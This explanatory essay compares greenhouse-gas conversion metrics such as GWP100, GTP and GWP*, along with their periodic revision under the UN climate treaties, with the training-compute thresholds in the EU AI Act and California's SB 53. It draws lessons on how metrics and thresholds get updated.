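# Training compute as a common measure for AI regulation, compared with greenhouse-gas metrics and their periodic revision

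## What do climate metrics and AI compute thresholds have in common?

Greenhouse-gas metrics are conversion factors that put methane, nitrous oxide and other gases on one scale with carbon dioxide (CO2). Climate treaties rely on them to add up countries' emissions of different gases. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, serves a similar purpose in AI law. Legislators in the European Union and California use it to identify the models whose developers must meet extra safety duties.

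Climate metrics and AI compute thresholds both use a number as a proxy for what people care about. Tonnes of CO2-equivalent stand in for harm to the climate, and a count of training operations stands in for how dangerous a model might be. Climate negotiators have used their scale since the 1990s, and scientists have updated its numbers several times. AI laws are much newer and have fixed numbers in their text, so AI regulators may be able to learn something from the climate experience. However, the two fields developed separately, and the comparison is an analogy that may hold only in some respects.

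### One scale for unlike things

A tonne of methane heats the planet far more than a tonne of CO2 at first, but most of the methane is gone within a couple of decades, while much of the CO2 stays for centuries. Adding the two tonnages gives a meaningless total. A treaty could avoid this by setting a separate limit for each gas. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, lists this as an alternative in its 2013 Fifth Assessment Report, along with sorting the gases into more than one basket. Under separate limits, however, a country that has already met its methane limit gets no credit for cutting more methane, even if that would be far cheaper than cutting CO2.

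The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 treated greenhouse gases as a single group, and countries later adopted a common metric for the Paris Agreement of 2015 as well. Tanaka, Boucher and colleagues (2021) explain in *Cost-effective implementation of the Paris Agreement using flexible greenhouse gas metrics* that a common metric lets governments compare countries' progress on their pledges, work out what a particular policy achieved, and trade emission credits. They call a metric an "exchange index", and the IPCC similarly uses the term "exchange rates".

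A metric is a rule that converts different things to one scale so that people can compare them or add them up. For greenhouse gases, multiplying the tonnes of a gas by its conversion factor gives the CO2-equivalent in tonnes of CO2.

### How the global warming potential works

The hard part is finding the factor. The usual one is the global warming potential, or GWP. Imagine releasing one kilogram of methane today and one kilogram of CO2 next to it. Each upsets the balance between the energy the planet receives and the energy it sends back to space. Scientists call this disturbance radiative forcing, and it fades as the gas leaves the air. Choose a number of years, called the time horizon, add up the forcing from each kilogram over those years, and divide:

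GWP = (forcing from 1 kg of the gas, integrated over the horizon) ÷ (forcing from 1 kg of CO2, integrated over the same horizon)

CO2 has a global warming potential (GWP) of 1 by definition. Methane has a lifetime of about 12 years, so the total heat trapped by a methane emission rises steeply and then levels off after roughly five decades. The total for an equal mass of CO2 keeps rising for centuries. Methane's GWP is the ratio of these two totals, so it falls as the time horizon gets longer. The IPCC's 2013 values for methane are 84 over 20 years (GWP20) and 28 over 100 years (GWP100).

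Suppose a gas field leaks 10 tonnes of methane. The same leak counts as 10 × 28 = 280 tonnes of CO2-equivalent under GWP100 and 10 × 84 = 840 tonnes under GWP20, although the physics is unchanged.

The difference matters when a government can afford either to plug this leak or to prevent 500 tonnes of CO2 from a power station, but not both. The leak counts as 280 tonnes of CO2 on the 100-year scale, which favours acting on the power station, but as 840 tonnes on the 20-year scale, which favours plugging the leak. The National Institute for Environmental Studies' *Lessening the cost of strategies to reach the Paris Agreement* (2021), a plain-language account of the study by Tanaka and colleagues, likewise explains that the time horizon influences which gas gets priority.

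### Where the 100 years came from

There is no physical reason for choosing a century. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC offered horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years as "candidates for discussion" and warned readers against giving them any special significance. Governments then adopted the 100-year version for Kyoto, and it became the default. In 2013 the IPCC wrote that there is "no scientific argument for selecting 100 years" over other choices. It called the choice of horizon a value judgement because it depends on how much weight people give to effects at different times.

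The weighting is crude. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) explains that the standard GWP gives full weight to every year up to the horizon and none to later years. GWP100 therefore counts heating in year 99 in full and ignores heating in year 101, although hardly anyone views the future that way.

Economists express such preferences in a more familiar way, as a discount rate, which is the yearly percentage by which they mark down future damage. The UN climate convention's *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023) records a meeting with governments that year at which IPCC scientists translated the metrics into discount rates. GWP100 is consistent with a rate of 3 to 5 per cent across a wide range of assumptions about damage, while GWP20 would imply more than 10 per cent. A government can use these rates only to check whether its choice of metric agrees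 with its other policies, since the scientists added that the rates do not help identify the right time horizon.

Climate metrics also depend on a choice of what to measure, as well as the time horizon. GWP adds up forcing over the horizon, while the global temperature change potential (GTP) is based on how much warmer the planet will be in a particular future year. The resulting values can differ widely, as in the IPCC's 2013 factors for methane.

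| Metric | What it compares with CO2 | Factor for methane | 10 tonnes of methane count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP20 | Forcing added up over 20 years | 84 | 840 tonnes |
| GWP100 | Forcing added up over 100 years | 28 | 280 tonnes |
| GTP20 | Temperature change in year 20 | 67 | 670 tonnes |
| GTP100 | Temperature change in year 100 | 4 | 40 tonnes |

GTP100 is so low because almost all of the methane, and most of the warming it caused, has gone by year 100. None of the four factors is a mistake, because two emissions that are equal in one respect are generally unequal in others. The IPCC warns that no metric can guarantee equivalence in every respect. Scientists can calculate the factor once people have decided what to compare and over how long, but the IPCC still puts the uncertainty in methane's GWP100 at about 40 per cent either way.

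### Training compute and the lines on it

AI models also differ from one another. Some write software and others generate video, and a test that suits one may be useless for another. Ideally, a regulator would decide which developers to watch by measuring danger directly, but reliable tests are slow and difficult, and nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet.

Training compute is much easier to obtain. Training consists of running a large amount of data through a model and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and the standard unit for counting it is the floating-point operation (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real numbers in the form a computer stores them. Training compute is the total number of these steps over the whole process.

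FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds). A developer running these chips at full rated speed would need some 53,000 of them to reach 10^25 FLOP in a week, or 5,300 to reach it in ten weeks. Reaching 10^26 would take ten times as many. That many chips is well beyond the reach of a hobbyist or a typical university department.

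Heim and Koessler think training compute is currently the best measure for deciding which models to examine more closely. Developers can estimate it before training starts, it costs little to calculate, and outsiders such as the companies that rent out the chips can check it. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. But they call compute an "imperfect proxy for risk", and want regulators to use it as an "initial filter" and then decide what to do next based on evaluations of the model itself.

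A threshold is a value above which legal duties begin. The European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

Developers may train models above the EU and California compute thresholds, however far above, but they take on legal duties when they do. In the EU, the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In California, the developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must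 also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Regulators do have stronger tools. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But these powers cover providers of general-purpose models both above and below the compute threshold, and the Commission has to decide to use them, because a large training run does not trigger them automatically.

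### Changing the conversion and moving the line

People who call for "updating" a rule of this kind may mean revising the metric, which changes how different things convert to a common scale. Or they may mean revising the threshold or target, which changes a value on that scale but not the scale itself.

Climate policy has repeatedly changed the factors it uses to convert greenhouse gases to a common unit. A table from the Offset Guide (2019) lists methane's GWP100 in successive IPCC reports: 21 in 1996, 23 in 2001, 25 in 2007 and 28 in 2013. The values changed because scientists improved their estimates of methane's lifetime and indirect effects, and because the atmosphere itself changed, which alters how much warming an extra kilogram causes. Publishing the new values did not require changing any emissions target.

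The choice of metric still affects how strict a limit is. Suppose a company emits 700 tonnes of CO2 and 10 tonnes of methane a year under a limit of 1,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Its total is 910 tonnes with the 1996 GWP100 factor for methane and 980 with the 2013 factor, so it complies either way. If the government switches to GWP20, the total rises to 1,540 and the company is far over the same limit. If the government switches to GTP100, the total falls to 740 and the company can emit a good deal more than before. The government could instead keep GWP100 and cut the limit to 900, which everyone would recognise as a decision to demand more.

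This is why the IPCC's scientists told the 2023 workshop to separate new values for an existing metric from a change to a new kind of metric. New values have so far made modest differences, smaller than the uncertainty in the values. A new kind of metric can change what an existing target requires, perhaps without anyone intending it, unless governments re-examine the target at the same time. A goal expressed in a metric's units depends on that metric, even though, as the IPCC put it in 2013, "Metrics do not define goals and policy".

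The same distinction between metric and threshold applies to AI. If the Commission raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, fewer models would be presumed to pose systemic risk, but each model's training compute would stay the same. A rule about which operations to count is part of the metric. If a model used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in its main training run and another 10^24 in later fine-tuning, it would be under the European threshold if the law counted only the main run, but over it, at 1.05 × 10^25, if the law counted both. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, while California's statute expressly includes later fine-tuning.

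Compute thresholds also involve a choice about weighting, which is easy to overlook because there is no visible conversion factor. Methane gets a factor of 28 because a tonne of it causes more warming than a tonne of CO2. The AI laws count every operation equally, whatever kind of model it goes into and however efficient the training method, which is like giving every gas a factor of 1. This may be a sensible simplification, but it would be a poor one if some architectures (the ways designers arrange a model's parameters) produced far more capability or danger per operation than others.

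The first question for AI law is therefore whether one compute scale is justified across architectures, and the second is whether legislators or regulators should revise the thresholds on a schedule. Tanaka and colleagues have similarly proposed reviewing climate metrics periodically as part of the Paris Agreement's global stocktake, the five-yearly assessment of countries' collective progress. Revision is already a pressing matter for AI. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the European threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Whether to raise or lower the threshold is also open to dispute. Better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it, but they also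 bring smaller developers within reach of the existing threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

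## What does a single fixed metric cost in climate policy?

A common metric saves money by letting a government, or the firms in a carbon market, cut whichever gas is cheapest to cut. Suppose a country has promised to cut its emissions by 2,800 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. It can avoid CO2 at its power stations for $60 a tonne, which would cost $168,000 in total. It can also plug methane leaks at its gas fields for $560 a tonne of methane. A tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of CO2 under GWP100, so the country could keep its promise by stopping 100 tonnes of methane, for $56,000.

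The country is relying on the factor being about right. If a tonne of methane were really worth only 10 tonnes of CO2, plugging the leaks would be equivalent to cutting only 1,000 tonnes of CO2, and the country would have delivered barely a third of its promise. It would still not have wasted its money, because it would have paid $56 per tonne of CO2 equivalent, slightly less than it costs to cut a tonne at the power stations.

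Economists in the 2000s came to a similar view. O'Neill (2003), in *Economics, Natural Science, and the Costs of Global Warming Potentials*, and Johansson and colleagues (2006) compared cutting CO2 alone with cutting several gases. The IPCC (2007) reports that they found including the other gases saves far more money than replacing GWPs with a perfect exchange rate would. Most of the savings come from having any metric at all, and the later dispute is about the smaller savings from a better one.

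### The ideal exchange rate

GWPs leave out economics. In *A Multi-Gas Approach to Climate Policy with and without GWPs* (2000), Richels objected that they do not reflect the damage warming causes and that they stay the same whichever target governments choose and however close it is. In *An alternative approach to establishing trade-offs among greenhouse gases* (2001), he and Alan Manne, an operations researcher at Stanford, proposed deriving the exchange rate between gases from the target.

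Stanford University's *Got methane?* describes the procedure. Governments first agree on a limit, such as 3 degrees of warming by 2100. The computer model MERGE then finds the cheapest way to stay within it, allowing for energy needs, the price of new technology and trade between nine world regions. The calculation also produces the relative value of each gas, so nobody has to choose it beforehand.

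A greenhouse gas's shadow price is the amount that one more tonne of its emissions would add to the total cost of staying within a climate limit. Dividing methane's shadow price by that of CO2 gives the global cost-effective potential (GCP), the exchange rate between the two gases at which staying within the limit costs least.

Johansson (2009), in *Economics vs. Physical-based Metrics for Relative Greenhouse Gas Valuations*, works through the mathematics. The problem is to minimise all future costs of cutting emissions, discounted at some yearly rate, on condition that the temperature never exceeds the limit. While the temperature is still below the limit, the warming from an extra tonne has no price. Once the temperature reaches the limit, somebody has to offset whatever warming the tonne is still causing by cutting emissions further. Only this later warming counts:

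GCP = (discounted cost of offsetting the warming that 1 kg of the gas causes once the limit applies) ÷ (the same cost for 1 kg of CO2)

Methane emitted 40 years before a limit applies adds much less to warming at that date than methane emitted ten years before, even though some of the warming outlasts the gas because the oceans give up heat slowly. Less than 4 per cent of a release remains in the air after 40 years, compared with 43 per cent after ten. The effect of CO2 changes far less over the same period, so the rate for converting methane into CO2-equivalent rises as the limit approaches.

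Johansson also offers a simpler approximation of the ratio. The cost of holding the temperature down is fairly steady once the temperature stabilises, so it roughly cancels out, leaving only the physics, the discount rate and the stabilisation date. The approximation still depends on a fixed temperature limit, without which the ratio has no definite value. Neither the European nor the Californian AI law sets a comparable limit on total risk.

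A limit set for a distant date also gives no weight to warming before then. Manne told Stanford's news service that cutting methane makes little sense unless the deadline is close. The IPCC describes a comparison in which models that traded gases at their GWPs cut methane substantially in the first three decades, while those that minimized total cost cut it very little until near the end. But with a near-term goal, such as a limit on how fast the planet warms, the cheapest path would also include early methane cuts. A GCP for 2100 does not account for concerns such as heatwaves in the next decade, which are a reason to cut methane early.

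### Five pathways in one model

In a 2021 study, Tanaka and colleagues estimated the cost of a fixed metric using a model called ACC2. The model combines a simplified simulation of the climate, the carbon cycle and atmospheric chemistry with marginal abatement cost curves for CO2, methane and nitrous oxide. Each curve shows the cost of cutting one more tonne of a gas, which rises as the cheap options run out. The model runs year by year to 2200, treats the world as one unit and discounts future costs at 4 per cent a year.

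The study covers five pathways. In one, warming rises to 2°C and stays there. In the other four, warming overshoots the target and then returns to it, either by 2100 (medium overshoot) or by 2150 (high overshoot). No pathway reaches 1.5°C without overshoot, because the model had no solution for that case under its default limits on how fast emissions can fall. The study treats only 2°C stabilisation and the medium 1.5°C overshoot as consistent with the Paris Agreement. The other three represent a world that does little for decades and then cuts emissions very deeply.

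For each pathway, the model first finds the cheapest mix of emission cuts without a metric. Imposing a metric then fixes the ratio between the marginal costs of cutting each gas. Under GWP100, if avoiding the last tonne of CO2 in some year costs $100, methane must be cut until avoiding the last tonne costs $2,800, and the same ratio applies every year. The temperature target must still be met, so a wrong ratio makes meeting it more expensive. The cost of the metric is the increase over the cheapest mix.

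On the way to 2°C stabilisation, methane's GCP starts below 28, passes it after 2040 and keeps rising until the temperature reaches 2°C in 2063. It then settles near the 50-year GWP. If the temperature overshoots the target, the rise comes later and is much steeper, and the GCP exceeds the GWP20 value of 84 shortly before the temperature returns to the target. The GCP is high at that stage because the world needs to cool quickly and cutting methane is a fast way to do it. Once the temperature is back at the target, rapid cooling is no longer needed and the GCP drops abruptly. The timing depends mostly on the year of final stabilisation and not at all on the year of peak warming.

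### The price of keeping one metric

The supplementary data from Tanaka and colleagues list the lowest possible cost of each pathway, in trillions of discounted 2010 US dollars, and the percentage that each choice of metric adds to that cost.

| Pathway | Peak warming | Lowest cost ($ trillion) | GWP100 | GWP20 | Best single GWP (its horizon) | Switching among three GWPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
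| 2°C stabilisation | 2.00°C | 75.1 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.7% (58 years) | 0.2% |
| 2°C, medium overshoot | 2.30°C | 66.1 | 2.1% | 5.2% | 1.9% (72 years) | 0.7% |
| 2°C, high overshoot | 3.05°C | 37.4 | 3.9% | 10.5% | 3.9% (106 years) | 2.2% |
| 1.5°C, medium overshoot | 1.98°C | 108.3 | 2.2% | 5.6% | 2.0% (74 years) | 0.7% |
| 1.5°C, high overshoot | 2.76°C | 55.3 | 4.0% | 10.9% | 4.0% (110 years) | 2.3% |

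Keeping GWP100 for good therefore adds 1.4 per cent to costs under 2°C stabilisation and 4.0 per cent, or about $2.2 trillion, under the high 1.5°C overshoot. Varying the climate's sensitivity to CO2, the discount rate and the cost curves gave a range of 0.6 to 2.5 per cent for the first figure and 2.5 to 5.5 per cent for the second.

GWP20, which appeals to people who worry about near-term warming, costs more than GWP100 on all five pathways. In the high 1.5°C overshoot pathway it adds 10.9 per cent, with a range of 9.0 to 11.7, because it forces expensive methane cuts decades before they help to meet the target. Spending on methane there is 167 per cent higher than on the cheapest path. GTP100 gives methane a factor of only 4, so methane cuts earn so little credit that the world has to make costlier CO2 cuts instead. This adds about 12 to 13 per cent on every pathway.

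Under 2°C stabilisation, using GWP100 raises the total cost by only 1.4 per cent, but the change in who pays is larger. Spending on methane cuts falls by a third and spending on CO2 cuts rises by 5 per cent, which farmers and power companies would notice.

Nobody designed GWP100 to minimise costs, but IPCC scientists at the 2023 workshop of the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, called its results close to least cost, "even if only accidentally so". They gave two reasons. First, its value for methane, 28, happens to be of the same order as the cost-effective rate for the next few decades. Second, the exact value affects little of the methane, because a large share is cheap to cut and some, especially in farming, would continue even at a very high price.

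### What switching would save

If the ideal rate keeps changing, no constant factor can match it. In the two high-overshoot pathways, even the best single GWP, chosen with full knowledge of the future, adds about 4 per cent to the cost. Tanaka and colleagues therefore tested a compromise in which policymakers use only familiar GWPs but can switch between them. For each year, the researchers used whichever of GWP100, GWP50 and GWP20 was closest to the GCP.

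Switching from one GWP to another over time beat the best single GWP in all 28 cases examined. Every pathway started with GWP100, and under 2°C stabilisation the switch to GWP50 came shortly before 2050. The paper concludes that GWP100 is adequate for the coming decades and that governments should reconsider it periodically, possibly in the global stocktake.

The extra cost depends heavily on how many GWPs are available. In the high 1.5°C overshoot case, using GWP100 alone adds 4.0 per cent to costs. A choice of two GWPs (GWP100 and GWP20) lowers this to 2.5 per cent, a choice of three to 2.3 per cent, and a choice of six, with time horizons from 10 to 500 years, to 0.46 per cent. Adding a single alternative to GWP100 therefore achieves about two-fifths of the saving available from six.

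With six options, however, the closest match at first is GWP500 or GWP200, both of which value methane below 28. The advice to keep GWP100 for now therefore depends partly on excluding the longest horizons. Strictly minimizing cost would give methane less weight today and much more later, while many campaigners want it to have more weight immediately.

The IPCC scientists at the workshop described another way of following the ideal rate, called dynamic GTP, whose horizon always ends in the year when warming is expected to peak. If that year were 2070, a 40-year GTP would apply to emissions in 2030, a 30-year GTP to those in 2040 and a 20-year GTP to those in 2050. They thought it could lower global costs by a few per cent, provided that policymakers anticipate the peak and companies can respond to a fast-rising price on methane. Tanaka and colleagues left it out because nobody has settled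 how it should work after the temperature stabilises.

### How much weight the savings can bear

The direction of the result is robust, but its size is modest. The paper finds that the choice of pathway affects cost much more than the choice of metric. The lowest cost ranges from $37 trillion to $108 trillion depending on the pathway, while switching metrics saves about $1 trillion in the high 1.5°C overshoot and $0.8 trillion under 2°C stabilisation. The cheap pathways cost less because they allow nearly 3°C of warming and put off much of the work to later years, when discounting shrinks its cost. They are still no bargain, because the totals include the cost of cutting emissions but exclude the damage from the extra heat.

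The largest percentages also come from the least realistic runs. To compare metrics, the study had to remove the model's limits on how quickly and how far the world can cut emissions, because some targets could not be reached with both the limits and a metric in place. On most pathways, removing the limits changes little. In the high 1.5°C overshoot, restoring them raises the total cost by 17.9 per cent even without a metric, more than four times the 4.0 per cent that GWP100 adds. The 4.0 per cent figure therefore assumes that the world can change its industries faster than the study considers plausible.

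The model also has a single global decision-maker who knows the future and cuts emissions wherever it is cheapest. Real governments do not know when the temperature will stabilise, and the Paris Agreement gives no date. A government that expected a quick return to 1.5°C might switch to GWP20 decades too early, and using GWP20 at the wrong time is costly. The paper acknowledges that countries and companies may respond to a changing metric in different ways, but it does not simulate this.

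Countries would not share the gains evenly either. Earlier studies that divided the world into regions and industries found that the choice of metric had marked effects on them even when the global effect was small, and Tanaka and colleagues expect overshoot to make these effects larger. According to the IPCC scientists at the workshop, GWP100 is cheaper than GTP100 for the world as a whole but may be more expensive for some countries and industries. Methane is a relatively large part of emissions in Argentina, Brazil, New Zealand and Nigeria, among others. Emitters like these have good reason to resist a shorter horizon, which would roughly double or triple the factor on their methane.

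The modelled savings do not subtract the cost of changing the metric. A real switch would mean renegotiating pledges, rewriting carbon market rules and altering the returns on projects such as landfill gas capture after investors had committed their money. Tanaka and colleagues recognise the problem and say that revisions should not disturb markets that rely on the metric, but they do not estimate these costs. A few large changes announced well ahead would probably preserve more of the savings than frequent small ones.

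### When the temperature pays instead

Other researchers have derived different numbers by asking a different question. Abernethy and Jackson (2021), in *Global temperature goals should determine the time horizons for greenhouse gas emission metrics*, ignore costs and simply end the horizon when warming should peak. They took 213 scenarios from ten models and fitted a line through the peak temperatures and their dates:

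year of peak = 1943 + 68 × peak warming in °C

This gives 2045 for a 1.5°C peak and 2079 for a 2°C peak, which are 24 and 58 years after 2021. Methane's GWP is 75 over 24 years and 42 over 58 years, so on this view the usual value of 28 is far too low. Both horizons are uncertain, with 90 per cent ranges of 7 to 41 years and 41 to 74 years.

For 2°C the two studies seem to agree, since 58 years is also the best single horizon in the ACC2 results for stabilisation. For 1.5°C they differ, with 24 years in Abernethy and Jackson and 74 or 110 in ACC2. Abernethy and Jackson assume that warming peaks at 1.5°C. In ACC2 it goes well past 1.5°C and returns to it by 2100 or 2150, so the date that matters for cost is much later. IPCC scientists told the workshop in 2023 that countries' commitments were not consistent with 1.5°C, which makes the 24-year horizon hard to justify as a forecast, though it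 remains a coherent choice for a government that intends to prevent the overshoot.

The 2021 study holds the temperature target fixed, so the metric's error only raises the financial cost of meeting it. Most actual pledges instead set a total in CO2-equivalent, so a fixed metric can also lead to more warming. Tanaka, Tibrewal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Aligning long-term climate mitigation with enhanced methane action*, using the Global Methane Pledge, under which 155 countries had agreed to cut methane by 30 per cent between 2020 and 2030.

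With existing pledges alone, the paper's model gives 1.987°C of warming in 2100. If the signatories add the methane cuts to those pledges, warming falls by 0.069°C. If they use the methane cuts to replace CO2 cuts of equal size under GWP100, it falls by only 0.020°C, and that gain disappears after 2100. The substitution leaves the CO2-equivalent total for 2030 unchanged, but it gains a brief cooling in return for extra CO2 that lasts for centuries. The paper recommends that countries add methane cuts without relaxing their CO2 targets, which means giving up some of the flexibility that makes cutting emissions cheaper under a common metric.

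### GWP* and what a metric is for

GWP100 compares a single release of methane with a single release of CO2. A newer method, GWP*, compares a single release of CO2 with a change in the yearly rate of methane emissions, usually over the previous 20 years. It does this because CO2 accumulates and methane breaks down. The warming from CO2 therefore depends on the total emitted over time, while the warming from methane depends on the current rate of emissions, since a steady source mostly replaces gas that is disappearing.

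A dairy industry that emits 100 tonnes of methane a year, with emissions falling by 0.3 per cent a year, would report about 2,800 tonnes of CO2-equivalent annually under GWP100. It would report roughly zero under GWP*, because methane emissions that fall at this rate add no further warming. If its emissions fell faster, GWP* would give a negative number, as it would for removing CO2 from the air.

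Supporters regard this as a correction. Lynch, Cain and colleagues (2020) argue that one fixed scaling factor can mislead when gases behave so differently, and that GWP* gives totals that correspond to actual warming. *CO2 removal to reach net zero warming of global methane and nitrous oxide emissions of livestock* compares GWP100 and GWP* in a scenario where livestock emissions fall continuously. Converting the emissions with GWP100 implies that their contribution to warming still grows to about 0.09°C by 2050, whereas with GWP* it levels off from 2025 and then shrinks to 0.005°C.

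The campaign group Feedback (2025) accepts GWP* as a way of tracking methane's effect on global temperature, but argues that a metric for emitters should compare the warming from a tonne of gas with a world where that tonne was never emitted. GWP* compares it with a world where past emissions continue. A large herd that has been warming the planet for decades can then appear harmless as long as it does not grow, while a poor country building up a small herd gets a large figure. Critics have called this unfair between countries, and several of the researchers behind GWP* replied in *Comment on 'unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics'* (Cain, Shine and colleagues, 2021).

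The two camps can agree on all the physics. At the workshop, the IPCC scientists distinguished "additional" warming, measured from today's temperature, from "marginal" warming, measured against a world without the emission in question. The two are nearly the same for CO2. They differ widely for methane, because past emissions have already warmed the planet by about 0.5°C and continuing emissions maintain much of that warming. The dairy industry causes no additional warming but a good deal of marginal warming.

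To judge whether a methane cut is cost-effective, a government needs the marginal figure, which is how much cooler the planet will be if the cut goes ahead. That figure is the same whether the methane comes from an old herd or a new one. GWP* is better suited to projecting temperatures from a whole series of emissions, particularly falling ones, for which cumulative totals under GWP100 track the warming poorly. Net zero also means different things under the two metrics. Net zero greenhouse-gas emissions generally lead to a slowly falling temperature under GWP100 and a roughly steady one under GWP*, so a country could weaken its net-zero promise by switching from GWP100 to GWP* without changing the wording.

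Tanaka and colleagues also object on practical grounds that GWP* depends on emissions from earlier decades and might require changes to the Paris Agreement itself. Switching between ordinary GWPs would be simpler. But researchers can use different metrics for different purposes. *Transparent framework to assess the revision of climate pledges after the first Global Stocktake* (Tibrewal, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) adds up countries' emissions with GWP100, then converts the methane with GWP* to estimate the temperature.

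## Does the Paris global stocktake revise the climate metric?

The global stocktake does not revise the climate metric. It assesses countries' collective progress towards the goals of the Paris Agreement, and countries are supposed to use the results when they write their next pledges. In 2021, Tanaka and colleagues proposed using the stocktake to review the metric, but governments have not adopted the proposal. Governments set the metric in separate decisions under the UNFCCC, where they have raised methane's conversion factor twice but have always kept the 100-year global warming potential.

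### How a stocktake works

Under the Paris Agreement, countries write their own pledges, which together may not be enough to meet the temperature goals. Article 14 therefore requires a stocktake every five years. The UNFCCC's *The second global stocktake* describes three stages. The first gathers and summarises information, including submissions from governments and others. In the second, the technical assessment, participants examine collective progress and look for opportunities to do more. In the third, governments discuss what the findings imply and negotiate an outcome. That outcome informs new pledges "in a nationally determined manner", so each country decides for itself how to respond.

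The first stocktake ended in 2023 at COP28, that year's UN climate conference. Governments concluded that they were not collectively on track. They called for transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems, and for tripling renewable energy capacity and substantially cutting methane by 2030. They also recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting greenhouse gases by 43 per cent between 2019 and 2030. That figure comes from the IPCC, which uses GWP100 to add the gases together, so the stocktake relied on the metric without reviewing it.

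The follow-up to the stocktake has been about acting on its results. *Negotiations on the Global Stocktake* (2025), a briefing from the American climate think tank C2ES, describes yearly meetings on how countries use the outcome in their pledges, and a separate dialogue on implementation that runs until 2028. The UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, an official history of the subject since 1995, lists no steps taken through the stocktake. The 2023 workshop on metrics took place a few months before the first stocktake ended but was held for a different body.

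### Where governments set the metric

That body is the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), where all the convention's member countries can negotiate technical questions before the yearly conference decides them. The first conference, in 1995, let countries add up their emissions using 100-year GWPs and also report a second time horizon. A year later the conference settled on the 100-year horizon alone.

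The Kyoto Protocol went further and required governments to review and revise the GWP values regularly. A revised value would apply only to commitment periods agreed after the revision, which protected existing targets. In 2011 governments asked SBSTA to start assessing by 2015 how the choice of metric would affect a third Kyoto period. According to the UNFCCC, SBSTA postponed the assessment in 2016 until governments began to consider a third period, which they have never done. A legal duty to review can evidently produce no result, and the same could happen with review clauses in AI law.

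The present rule dates from December 2018, when governments adopted decision 18/CMA.1, the reporting rulebook for the Paris Agreement. Countries must add up their emissions using GWP100 values from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, or from a later report if they all agree to it. The Fifth Assessment Report gives several values for methane. The usual one is 28, but the value is 30 for fossil methane and 34 when the effect of warming on the carbon cycle is included. Tanaka and colleagues pointed out that the decision did not specify whether to include the carbon-cycle effect. In 2021, governments settled on 28 by naming a particular table and excluding its value for fossil methane.

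In 2022 countries extended the same values to all reporting under the convention, with a deadline of 31 December 2024. The UNFCCC decision, *Common metrics used to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence*, also lets countries report supplementary totals in other metrics, such as GTP.

Both decisions provide for a review by 2028, but neither requires governments to reconsider the choice of metric:

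- The 2018 decision tells SBSTA to review the whole reporting rulebook, drawing on countries' experience of reporting and of having experts check their reports. Cost is not among the grounds. Later reviews will happen only when governments think them appropriate.
- The 2022 decision commits governments to consider, at the same time, whether the metric's values need updating. It does not mention replacing GWP100.

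Countries can still switch to another metric if they all want to. In a June 2022 draft, UNFCCC negotiators put square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement, around a phrase that appeared to tie any further decision to GWP100 values from a later IPCC report. The final text omits the phrase.

Nothing has changed since. In 2022 SBSTA postponed its next discussion of metrics to 2027. The UNFCCC (2026) agenda for SBSTA's June session has two methodological items, one on a data interface and the other on aviation and shipping fuel.

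### New values for the same metric

The treaties have followed the IPCC's revisions of methane's GWP100 slowly and have skipped some of them.

| IPCC report | Methane's GWP100 | Use under the UN climate treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Second (1996) | 21 | Kyoto's first period; developed countries' inventories before 2015 |
| Third (2001) | 23 | Never adopted |
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | Kyoto's second period; developed countries' inventories from 2015 |
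| Fifth (2013) | 28 | Paris Agreement reports; all reporting under the convention by the end of 2024 |
| Sixth (2021) | About 27, or 30 for fossil methane | Not adopted so far |

In 2001 the IPCC raised its value for methane's 100-year global warming potential from 21 to 23, but a year later governments confirmed that everyone should keep using 21. The next value, 25, took eight years to reach developed countries' inventories, and the one after that, 28, took 11 years to become compulsory for all countries.

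Developed countries began using 25 as methane's global warming potential in 2015, but the guidelines for developing countries still recommended 21. So 1,000 tonnes of methane could count as 25,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent in one country's report and 21,000 in another's. SBSTA had this sort of mismatch in mind when it called for "consistent and synchronized" requirements in 2022.

The revisions barely affect a pledge to cut emissions by a percentage, but a change of time horizon can affect it much more. Suppose a country emits 1,000 tonnes of CO2 and 20 tonnes of methane, then cuts its CO2 to 700 tonnes and leaves its methane unchanged. Its total falls by 21 per cent if each tonne of methane counts as 21 tonnes of CO2, by 20 per cent at 25 and by 19 per cent at 28. Under GWP20, where methane counts as 84, the total falls by only 11 per cent. The same cut would therefore meet a 19 per cent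 pledge at any of the first three values but fall well short of it under GWP20.

### Bringing the metric into the stocktake

Tanaka and colleagues want the inputs to the stocktake's technical stage to include an assessment of the metric's cost-effectiveness. If GWP100 had become a poor fit, the stocktake could recommend changing the reporting rulebook to a GWP with a shorter time horizon.

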